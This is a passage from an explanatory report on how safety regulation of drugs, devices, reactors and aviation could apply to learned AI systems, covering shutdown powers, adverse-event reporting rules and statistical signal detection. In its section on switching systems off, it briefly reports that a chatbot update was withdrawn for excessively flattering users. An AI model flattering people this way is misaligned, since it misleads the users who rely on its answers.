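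The FDA can impose a hold before anyone has been hurt if the company has not supplied enough safety data. The company must then satisfy the agency before it can proceed, which puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information. A hold also lets the FDA respond to harms that nobody expected, but a company cannot predict a hold as precisely as a reactor operator can predict a trip.

The FDA has less direct control once it has approved a product. In July 2025 it put several of Sarepta Therapeutics' gene-therapy trials on hold after three patients who received the company's treatments died of liver failure. It also asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, an approved treatment for muscular dystrophy. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. If Sarepta had kept refusing, the FDA would have had to begin formal proceedings against the product's licence.

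The more often a monitoring board looks at a trial's results, the more likely it is to see a difference that is only chance. If a drug has no effect and the board would stop the trial for any difference that chance would produce 5% of the time, the risk of stopping wrongly is 5% with one look and about 14% with five evenly spaced looks. Boards therefore often demand much stronger evidence at early looks, such as a difference that chance would produce only once in 1,000 trials. They usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

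In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, on about 15,000 people. The trial's safety board found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. If the drug had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have occurred less than 1% of the time. The board advised stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial on 2 December. Pfizer had the final say, but continuing against that advice would have been very hard to defend.

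A regulator that monitored a learned system continuously would face the same problem. If it checked the insulin controller's low readings over every overlapping 14-day period, some patients would eventually cross the 1% limit by chance. The regulator could review a first crossing and require a shutdown only if the crossings continued, but it would have to write that rule before seeing the results.

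### Making violations unprofitable

Operators may ignore a required response if the penalty is small. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic in 1968. If a company gains *G* by breaking a rule, and the authority detects the violation with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*, the expected fine is *pF*. A company that cares only about money will comply if

*pF* > *G*

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by breaking the rule and has a 10% chance of being caught. To deter it, the fine must exceed $500 million. If the company has only $200 million, no fine can deter it unless the chance of detection is above 25%. Better detection is often the cheaper remedy. At a 90% chance of detection, a fine of $56 million would be enough.

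If a regulator withdraws permission to operate, it does not have to work out what the violation was worth or collect a huge fine. The operator stops gaining from the violation, and its losses grow until the fault is fixed. The regulator still has to detect the violation, and the operator may keep what it has already earned.

A shutdown can cost a company far more than a fine, as it did at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking coolant had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold the pressure. The plant stayed shut for two years, and its owner, FirstEnergy, spent around $600 million on repairs and replacement power. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million. If a company expected a 10% chance of detection, a fine of that size would deter violations worth up to about $545,000, while a $600 million loss would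 deter violations worth up to $60 million.

High costs can also make a regulator reluctant to act. The NRC had asked for inspections of the lids on vulnerable reactors by the end of 2001, and its staff had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February. Its inspector general later concluded that the agency had decided this largely to spare the company money. No reading at Davis-Besse had crossed a limit that required a shutdown, so officials had to use their judgement. A rule that requires a shutdown at a fixed value gives officials less room to delay because of the cost.

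### Switching off a learned system

Under condition 4, whoever must respond when a limit is crossed also needs the power to do so. For many learned systems, it is unclear what a shutdown would involve.

When a system crosses a limit, the regulator needs to know how well the work is done without that system before it can choose the right response. For example, a hospital tool that detects strokes on brain scans might be allowed to miss 5% of strokes, but miss 6% after the hospital buys a new scanner. If doctors working alone miss 8%, switching the tool off would increase missed strokes from 60 to 80 in every 1,000. If they miss 4%, switching it off would reduce missed strokes to 40.

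Staff may get worse at working without the tool as they come to rely on it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes might explain some of the drop. Still, it suggests that a hospital could gradually lose the ability to switch a tool off safely.

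Limiting conditions offer a partial solution. A regulator could allow a hospital to use the stroke tool only while enough staff can read scans without it, and require regular tests of those staff members' accuracy. If the tool crossed its limit, the hospital could switch it off for the affected scanner and have a second doctor check scans from the others. These measures would cost money and take up some of the staff time the tool was supposed to save, but without them nobody would dare enforce the limit.

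A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers can usually withdraw it quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users excessively. The company restored an earlier version, so people could keep using ChatGPT. Such a rollback is often better than a complete shutdown, if the developer has kept an earlier version that meets the limit. OpenAI alone decided when to withdraw the update and what should replace it, whereas a reactor operator that crosses a safety limit needs the NRC's permission to restart.

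Rolling back to an earlier version of a model will not help if that version has the same fault. The developer may then have to block one use of the model or withdraw it altogether. Other companies may have built the model into products the developer knows little about, so an order to stop within an hour could cut off a hospital as well as a fraudster. Even a planned withdrawal can be difficult. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored access for paying subscribers within days. A regulator could reduce the disruption by requiring developers to record which customers use a model for critical work and to arrange a substitute for them in advance.

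Neither approach works once a developer has published a model's weights, the fitted numbers needed to run it. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies. The FDA recovered nearly all of Massengill's elixir in 1937 because the company had shipped a fixed number of bottles and knew where it had sent them. A person who downloads a model can make any number of copies, and each works without the developer's help.

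An authority could still order websites to stop distributing the weights and companies to stop using them. That might prevent much of the ordinary commercial use, but probably not deliberate misuse by someone with a private copy. The authority could also fine the developer or withdraw its permission to operate, but this would do little to stop other people from running copies they already have. Condition 4 therefore fails after publication for harms that a private user could cause. An enforceable limit would have to apply before the weights are released, for example by requiring the developer to pass specified tests.

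Open publication helps people who depend on a model. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the product without warning. But the hospital, not the developer, would have to carry out any order to stop using that copy.

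## What counts as an adverse event and when it must be reported

A reactor operator who crosses a safety limit must shut down the reactor and notify the NRC. Drugs often have no such limit, and the first sign of trouble may be a patient who falls ill. A law that requires companies to report harm therefore has to define which illnesses count and how soon companies must report them.

### Terms from drug safety

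The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry groups, defined the main terms for drugs in a 1994 guideline called E2A. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a patient who has received a drug, whether or not the drug caused it, so a leg broken while skiing counts. An adverse reaction is a harmful and unintended response to the drug, so there must be at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

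The US rule for drugs in trials, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, adds a category between adverse events and adverse reactions. A suspected adverse reaction is an event that some evidence suggests the drug caused, whereas an adverse reaction is one the drug did cause.

"Serious" describes an event's outcome, not how intense it felt, so a severe headache that passes is not serious. An event is serious if it leads to death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting or significant incapacity, or a birth defect. Doctors may also count an important event that could lead to one of these without treatment, such as a convulsion at home. A mild allergic reaction does not count as life-threatening just because a stronger one could have killed the patient.

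An adverse event is "unexpected" if the company has not listed it, either in the brochure that tells trial doctors what is known about the drug or, for a drug on sale, in the labelling. An event that is worse than the one listed also counts as unexpected. For example, if the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of a patient's liver tissue is unexpected. A side effect known from similar drugs is unexpected too until the company lists it for this one. These rules stop a company from making every harm "expected" with a vague warning. Without similar rules, a developer of a learned system could do the same by stating that its product sometimes makes mistakes.

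### Why suspicion is enough

A single case rarely proves what caused it. A doctor who saw one baby with malformed limbs in 1960 could not have known that thalidomide was responsible, and the link became visible only when someone put many such cases together. If doctors and companies had to prove the cause before reporting, the regulator would receive few of the cases it needed to identify that cause. The company would also be judging a question in which it had a large financial interest. Both US drug rules state that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason not to report.

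Whether a company needs evidence that a drug caused an event before urgently reporting it depends on where the report comes from. Under eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a company must quickly report every serious and unexpected event that a doctor or patient tells it about, "whether or not considered drug related". People who contact a company about a drug usually suspect it already. Doctors in a trial record every illness, including those the patients would have had anyway, so the trial rule requires some evidence of a link before the company sends an urgent report. The E2A guideline requires less evidence and excludes very few events, since it treats a link as a reasonable possibility if nobody can rule it out.

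One case can be enough evidence if drugs are a well-known cause of the condition, as with some severe skin reactions. If the illness is common, the company has to compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 2,000 older patients and a placebo to another 2,000, and 2% of such patients normally have a heart attack each year. A single heart attack in the drug group would be almost no evidence that the drug caused it. If 60 patients on the drug and 40 on the placebo have one, the difference is worth investigating, although chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The trial rule requires the company to report a higher rate in the treated group but doesn't specify how much higher, so the company has to use judgement.

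### Who reports, and how fast

eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the reactor deadlines for notification in the first hours, and eCFR's *Licensee event report system* sets the deadline for the written report. The device row below follows part 803 of the FDA's regulations, and the aviation row follows EU Regulation 376/2014.

| Activity | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline |
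|---|---|---|---|
| Drug in a US trial | Company running the trial, to the FDA and the trial's doctors | Serious and unexpected suspected reactions | 15 days after deciding that the event qualifies; for deaths and life-threatening reactions, the FDA must hear within 7 days of the company's first receiving the information |
| Drug on sale in the US | Company holding the approval, to the FDA | Serious and unexpected events, whatever the cause | 15 days after first receiving the information |
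| Medical device in the US | Manufacturer, to the FDA | Deaths and serious injuries the device may have contributed to; malfunctions likely to contribute to one if they recurred | 30 days after becoming aware; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
| US power reactor | Operator, to the NRC | Emergencies, and emergency departures from the operating limits | 1 hour |
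| | | Shutdowns that the operating limits require, and most unplanned trips of a running reactor | 4 hours |
| | | Serious degradation of the plant, or a condition that could have disabled a safety function | 8 hours |
| | | A written account of most of these events and some others | 60 days after discovery |
| European aviation | Pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff, usually to their employer, which reports to the authority | Listed occurrences that may pose a significant risk to safety | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the employer |

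Drug companies must also report less urgent events every quarter for the first three years after approval, and every year after that. If a company fails to keep records or file the required reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

The deadlines are shortest where the authority might have to help within hours. In 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC began requiring a call within an hour for 12 types of event, according to its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. Later amendments separated emergencies from other events and gave operators four or eight hours to report many of the non-emergencies. In 2018 a petitioner asked the agency to drop all the immediate calls for non-emergencies. The NRC's staff instead drafted a rule to remove six of the requirements, because they judged that the events were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action or were already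 tracked elsewhere. They estimated the change would save the industry about $4 million in running costs and the NRC about $5 million. A reporting duty can evidently cost the regulator as much as the companies, which matters for any scheme that would collect reports on millions of AI decisions.

The reporting deadlines for reactors may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed updating the reporting of non-emergency events as part of a wider overhaul of its reactor rules (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance timeline gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final version.

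### What should trigger a report

The drug rules mostly require a report only after something has happened to a patient. The other rules in the table also cover near misses. A device manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. In European aviation, an occurrence includes an event that could endanger an aircraft if left uncorrected. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give a regulator evidence sooner. But someone has to judge what would have happened, and a manufacturer may be too optimistic.

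Objective triggers avoid much of the argument over whether an event must be reported. If a running reactor trips unexpectedly, the operator must call the NRC within four hours, whatever the cause and whether or not there was any danger. An inspector can compare the plant's records with the calls it made. The same deadline applies when an operator plans a news release about an event that affects public health and safety. This is a crude test of importance, but it is easy to check. For a learned system, a regulator could use events such as a safety filter blocking a dose or a developer withdrawing a new version. US crash reporting for self-driving vehicles also relies largely on observable facts. Such triggers produce many unimportant reports and miss failures that set off no alarm.

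The deadline also depends on when the reporter is considered to know about the event. For most trial reports, the 15 days start when the company decides that the event qualifies, so a slow decision delays the report. For a marketed drug, the 15 days start when the company first receives the information. If a distributor receives it instead, the distributor has five days to pass it on, so the FDA may wait 20 days in all. A device manufacturer is generally considered aware of an event as soon as any of its employees is.

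None of these starting points works well if the evidence is in a log that nobody has read. A company that avoided reading its logs could truthfully say it knew of no failures. Drug companies are less able to do this because they must promptly review safety information from any source, including unpublished papers. A law for learned systems would need to impose a similar duty. Automated searches would not be enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

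### Definitions of an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published a definition in 2024 that others have widely used. An AI incident is a single event, a series of events or a circumstance in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
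- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD definition covers far more kinds of harm than the drug rules do, but it is narrower in counting an event as an incident only if the AI system led to the harm, which may take months to establish. A drug company can recognise an adverse event before anyone has worked out the cause. A reporting law that borrowed the OECD definition should therefore require companies to report suspected incidents.

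The definition also excludes near misses, which the OECD calls "AI hazards". Sidhu and colleagues find that existing definitions differ on whether to include harm that has not occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", so an event can qualify without proof or injury. Another collection, AIAAIC, includes events that could cause harm, but only if they become public. Among laws, the EU's AI Act mostly requires actual harm, while California's law also covers some dangerous deception by a model before anyone is hurt. The same event could therefore appear in one count and be missing from another, so a difference between two totals may not show which systems are safer.

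A legal duty to report needs a narrower definition of an adverse event than a public database does, because leaving an event out of the database breaks no law. Gailmard and colleagues recommend that mandatory reporting start with narrowly defined, severe events and that voluntary reporting cover lesser harms, because vague duties discourage reporting or produce a lot of poor data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, would add a third channel for the public and journalists. In its review of other industries, CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

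### Four hard cases

Suppose the insulin controller in a hospital proposes ten times the right dose and a nurse cancels it. The patient is unharmed, so this is neither an adverse event under the drug rules nor an incident under the OECD's definition. The device rule probably requires a report, because the same error could kill someone if it happened again. But a malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended, and a manufacturer that promised only 99% accuracy might argue that one bad dose was within specification.

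The NRC does not require its eight-hour call for the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system was available. A hospital might say that a nurse who caught a bad dose was the backup. That would be reasonable if checking each dose was part of the nurse's job and the hospital had tested how often nurses catch errors, but not if the nurse only happened to glance at the screen. If nurses catch 19 in 20 bad doses, a regulator that receives reports only of harm will learn of at most one error in 20.

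A hiring model can harm people without anyone being able to identify the victims. Suppose the model lowers the chance of a job offer from 10% to 9% for 10,000 applicants with gaps in their work history. About 100 of them lose an offer they would otherwise have had, but none of them can tell, so voluntary reporting will not reveal the harm. If employers fill the same number of posts, other applicants get those jobs and total hiring does not change.

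The trial rule's comparison between groups is a better model for this case. With 10,000 affected applicants and 10,000 similar ones whom the model did not mark down, a difference of 100 offers would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. An employer with 1,000 in each group would expect a difference of only 10, which could easily arise by chance. The duty to compare should therefore fall on the company that sells the model, which can pool results from many employers. Whether the difference is an incident under the OECD's definition may depend on the law. It could be one if the applicants' employment gaps came mostly from maternity leave, since the model might then be discriminating unlawfully against women.

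A slow decline in performance has no obvious date from which to count a reporting deadline. Suppose the hospital tool that detects strokes misses 4% of them when new, and its miss rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. After ten months the rate would be 5%. In a hospital that sees 200 strokes a year, that is about two more missed strokes a year, which doctors are unlikely to notice. The drug rules count a drug's failure to work as an adverse event, so by analogy each missed stroke could be reported. But a manufacturer that had disclosed a 4% miss rate would expect some misses, and the reports would look routine.

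When there is no single event to report, exceeding a limit can count as the event. Trial sponsors must report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious suspected reaction above the rate they have listed. Reactor operators must generally report within 60 days any operation that their operating limits prohibited. Similarly, a regulator could require the tool's manufacturer to state a miss rate, test it every month and report when it exceeds 5%. The NRC exempts "normal and expected wear or degradation" from one of its reporting rules. Copying that exemption for learned systems would be a mistake, because accuracy often declines as patients and equipment change, and the decline can be unsafe even if the manufacturer expected it.

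Suppose a million insulin pumps run the same policy, which doubles the dose after a rare sequence of sensor readings, and 12 patients end up in hospital. Counting patients gives 12 events, counting flaws gives one, and counting exposed pumps gives a million. According to Sidhu and colleagues, how to count harm from one model across many people or deployments is still an open problem.

A regulator needs all three numbers. Twelve reports could go to different staff who never connect them, while a single report might not show how many people were hurt. The NRC requires a written report when one cause disables two independent sets of equipment that do the same safety job, because each is meant to back up the other. Copies of a policy share every flaw, so a second pump running the same version can't be relied on as a backup. The manufacturer could file one report for the flaw, giving the policy's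 version and the number of pumps that run it, and attach a report for each patient. Drug reports already record the lot number, and reactor reports record the model number of each failed component. The policy's version number would let a hospital check whether its pumps have the flaw before another patient is hurt.

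## How reports become findings

One report rarely proves a cause, so regulators look for a signal, a pattern in reports that suggests a new causal link and warrants investigation. The FDA says it used to process about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to cosmetics, in seven separate databases. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a single replacement launched on 11 March 2026. Regulators start with arithmetic because there are too many reports to compare by reading them.

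### Comparing one drug with all the others

Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they can't work out how often it harms them. They can still compare the kinds of harm that people report. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one drug and 20,000 about all the others:

| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

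The proportional reporting ratio divides the drug's share of liver-failure reports by the share for the other drugs:

(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (200 ÷ 20,000) = 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed screening criteria that regulators and researchers still use. A drug and event meet the criteria if there are at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, and chance alone produces a value of 4 or more about 5% of the time. The chi-squared value in the example is about 141.

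Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 new drugs in Britain's Yellow Card database and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease under treatment. The other 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

The ratio is unreliable when counts are small. Suppose a drug has so few reports that one would expect only 0.02 of them to mention a certain rare condition. A single report then gives a ratio of 50. Bayesian methods start from the assumption that most drugs and events are unrelated, and they pull the ratio towards 1 until enough reports accumulate. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count:

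(1 + 0.5) ÷ (0.02 + 0.5) = 2.9

The same correction hardly changes the ratio of observed to expected reports when the count is large. If liver failure were equally common in all reports, about 2.2 of the drug's 200 reports would mention it. The ratio is 9.2 before the correction and 7.7 after it. If the regulator also requires the lower end of a 95% interval to exceed 1, one or two reports can never produce a signal.

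The choice of formula matters less than the choice of threshold, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). A low threshold gives staff too many false signals, while a high one delays the discovery of real reactions. Even so, screening seems to save time. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010) describes an evaluation in which the agency's method found problems significantly earlier than routine monitoring in about 54% of cases.

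### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely, because the calculation does not include the number of people who took the drug. 20 cases would be 1 in 500 users if 10,000 people took it and 1 in 500,000 if 10 million did, but the ratio would be the same.

The ratio can also change when the risk does not. Suppose 100 of the drug's 200 reports concern a rash, and the manufacturer removes the dye that causes it. Once those reports stop, liver failure makes up 20 reports in 100 and the ratio doubles to 20, although the drug causes liver failure no more often than before. Reports about other drugs can also hide a signal. If the database gained 1,000 reports of liver failure from a drug already known to cause it, liver failure's share of reports for other drugs would rise to 5.7% and the original ratio of 10 would fall to 1.75,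 below the threshold. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) recommends repeating the calculation without the well-known drug if this masking seems likely.

A high ratio is therefore only a reason to look further. Reviewers check whether the reaction is already on the label, then read the reports to judge whether the illness followed the drug at a plausible interval and whether something else could explain it. FDA officials Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, say this assessment still rests mainly on expert judgement. Software can help sort the reports, but in their view it is not accurate enough to work without human review. A firm conclusion usually needs a separate study that compares people who took the drug with people who did not.

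### The rotavirus vaccine of 1999

RotaShield, a vaccine against a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States after the FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one segment of bowel folds into the next and blocks it. The difference could have been due to chance, so the manufacturer listed the condition on the label and officials watched for reports of it.

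By 7 July 1999 the national vaccine database held 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US public health agency, compares them with the number one would expect by chance. Infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses, and before the vaccine about 51 in 100,000 infants a year had gone to hospital with the condition. In the week after each dose, one would therefore expect

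1,500,000 × (7 ÷ 365) × (51 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 15 cases

Only 11 of the infants vaccinated before June had fallen ill within a week of a dose, which was reassuring on its own. But the CDC knew that doctors fail to report many cases, and two other sources also suggested a risk. In Minnesota the rate in the week after vaccination was 292 per 100,000 infants a year, and a Californian health plan found a similar rate. Neither source had enough cases to be conclusive. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine on 16 July anyway, partly because the rotavirus season was still months away and a pause would do little harm.

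Larger studies confirmed the link. In one that covered 19 states, vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to have the condition three to seven days after the first dose, with a plausible range of 13 to 110 times. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, the manufacturer recalled the vaccine and the government's advisers withdrew their recommendation in October. The estimated excess risk was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 11,000 vaccinated infants. More than 500,000 infants had received the vaccine, so it probably caused at least 45 cases.

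The reports led officials to the right question, which they answered with comparison studies. The count alone would not have given the CDC a reason to stop.

### Why the counts mislead

Most harm is never reported to a regulator. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug reactions and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, or about one report for every 17 reactions. The CDC estimated a much lower rate, about 50%, for intussusception after the rotavirus vaccine, but that estimate came after heavy publicity.

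Under-reporting varies over time, so a regulator can't correct for it by multiplying every count by the same factor. By the end of 1999, the vaccine database held 112 reports of intussusception that had begun before mid-August, over seven times as many as it had held in early July. Doctors had already stopped giving the vaccine, so most of the increase came from people reporting older cases. If the share of cases reported rose from 6% to 12%, the count would double with no change in the harm. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies find publicity distorts signals less than people once thought, but this distortion remains a serious problem for anyone who reads a trend from raw totals.

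Duplicate reports cause a different error. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same liver failure, and those three reports would meet the three-case criterion even though only one person was ill. Regulators use software to find matching reports, but some duplicates usually remain.

### Testing a rate as it accumulates

To avoid relying on voluntary reports, the CDC set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink with four American health plans in 1990, and it later grew to ten plans with over nine million members. The plans' records show who received which vaccine and when, and who later fell ill. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013), an account by one of the researchers involved, describes how the project began checking new vaccines every week in 2005.

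Each week the researchers compare the cases so far with the number expected from past rates. Like a drug trial's monitoring board, they have to allow for repeated looks, so they use a test designed for them. If *c* is the number of cases and *μ* the expected number, and *c* is larger, one version of the test calculates

*μ* − *c* + *c* × ln(*c* ÷ *μ*)

and signals when the result crosses a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the threshold is 3.6. For the rotavirus vaccine, 30,000 doses would lead one to expect about 0.3 cases in the following week. At an excess of about 1 case per 10,000 doses, there would typically be 3, which gives a result of about 4.2 and a signal. The actual vaccine reached 1.5 million doses before the suspension. This calculation assumes that the researchers learn of every case promptly, but the method also worked on real records. When the team replayed old data week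 by week, it found the rotavirus link fairly easily.

Weekly surveillance later showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as two separate injections, and the CDC changed its advice for the first dose. Surveillance can also clear a product. After reports of a rare nerve disease in teenagers who had received a meningitis vaccine, the health plans' data showed no increase, and vaccination continued.

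Exposure data do not remove every error. In an early test, an old whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement. The health plans had become better at recording seizures, which made the newer vaccine look worse until the researchers adjusted for the trend. Follow-up is also inconsistent. Of 18 published studies covered by *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of this kind of surveillance, two-thirds looked only for signals and reported no fuller study of any they found.

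### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

Aviation has tackled under-reporting by making it safer for people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an approach clearance and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning to TWA.

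The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA transferred the programme to NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots. NASA's staff may phone the person who sent a report to ask for details. They then remove names and other identifying information and add the report to a public database.

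The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation but normally waives the fine or suspension. For the waiver to apply, the pilot must have reported the event within 10 days, the violation must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

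Once NASA has removed the names from the reports, the FAA cannot use them to identify a careless pilot, and a passenger cannot find out which airline had a near miss. Immunity also affects which mistakes people report, since a pilot has more reason to report an error that radar has probably recorded than one that nobody saw. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how often an error happens.

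Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages the reports needed for learning. They suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. For the insulin controller, the manufacturer could have a public duty to report every time the limit is crossed, with a penalty for failing to do so, while nurses and engineers could report near misses in confidence to a body with no power to punish them. Immunity should cover only those individuals, because a manufacturer with immunity could escape a penalty for a fault it had known about for months by reporting it just before an inspector arrived.

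### What AI incident databases can show

Most public evidence about AI incidents comes from the news. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database largely from press reports, and the OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched both sources for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026).

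The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the number of matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harmful events rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries about broad patterns, one of them an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

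These databases can show that a kind of harm has occurred, and the details may help a developer prevent it. The databases also give a minimum for the number of cases. But journalists favour sudden, dramatic events, especially in English, so a chatbot's part in a death is far more likely to appear than a hiring model's small bias against thousands of applicants. Wei and Heim add that the entries often lack the information engineers would need to learn from them.

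Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods. They call a trend "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling. They decline to classify the trend when the evidence is too weak, as with cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

For chatbots and self-harm, they started from OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to American users of all chatbots, this gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then estimated how many received a bad response:

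| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The trend was classified as "mitigating" because total harm rose by two-thirds while harm per conversation fell by almost half. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates gave that label a weight of only 59%.

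The separation improves on counting news stories, but this result depends heavily on data from one company. The number of conversations appears in both estimates, so it largely cancels out when one is divided by the other. That leaves the share of bad responses, which comes from OpenAI's own tests of its models on difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues assume that other companies' chatbots performed the same way. Nobody knows how many of the 4 million bad responses led to an injury.

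### Which methods would work for learned systems

Gailmard and colleagues propose a system to collect structured reports from developers and from the people and companies that use their models. They argue that it must give both groups a reason to report, handle large numbers of reports and fit into existing government systems. Methods from medicine can help with parts of this, though the best-known one is probably the least useful.

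The proportional reporting ratio works because a drug database covers thousands of products, most of which do not cause a given event. A few companies supply most general-purpose AI, and their models may share faults. If every chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines equally often, each would have a ratio of about 1 and none would stand out. The method might suit a market with many different products, such as AI medical devices, if reports used common categories and named the product.

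Investigating a single case could be easier than in medicine, because a developer can rerun a saved policy on the same inputs as often as it likes, while a doctor cannot safely keep giving a patient a suspect drug. If the insulin controller doubles the dose every time it receives a certain sequence of readings, the cause of the dose is clear, though whether the dose put the patient in hospital is still a medical question. This works only if the developer has kept the exact version of the policy and the inputs, which for a chatbot means storing private conversations.

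Weekly surveillance is the most promising method to copy, because logs can record exposure more completely than medicine ever has. In 1999 the rotavirus vaccine's manufacturer could only estimate how many of the 1.8 million doses it distributed had reached infants. An insulin pump can record every dose and the version of the policy that chose it, but not whether the patient later went to hospital. The health plans could link vaccines to illnesses because they held both sets of records. A chatbot's developer has a record of the conversation but not of what the user did next. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident can also be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build a model into their products.

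Frequent updates can also make harm harder to detect. Suppose an old version of the controller sends 4 patients a month to hospital and a new version sends 8. With the same test and threshold as before, a typical month gives a result of 1.5, well short of a signal, while three months give 4.6, which is enough. If the manufacturer released a new version every month and the regulator restarted the count each time, the regulator would usually miss a doubling of the harm. The regulator should therefore keep one count for each version and another across all versions, since the combined count alone could dilute the effect of a single bad version.

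The Vaccine Safety Datalink also offers a way to protect privacy. Its coordinating centre sends a program to each health plan, which runs it on its own records and returns only the figures needed. A regulator could do the same with AI companies and receive weekly counts of uses and suspected harms without copying anyone's conversations. But unlike the health plans, which did not make the vaccines, an AI company would be counting the failures of its own product, and it could lower the total by changing what it classified as a failure. It could also revise earlier weeks' counts, which would undermine the test, since *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that most sequential methods assume earlier data stay the same. The regulator would need to set the definitions in advance, keep every submission, and have someone outside the company compare a sample of the counts with the original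 logs.

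## Putting the limit into the learning problem

Surveillance detects harm only after patients have suffered it. A developer can try to prevent some of that harm by building the safety limit into the system's training.

### Reward, cost and a limit

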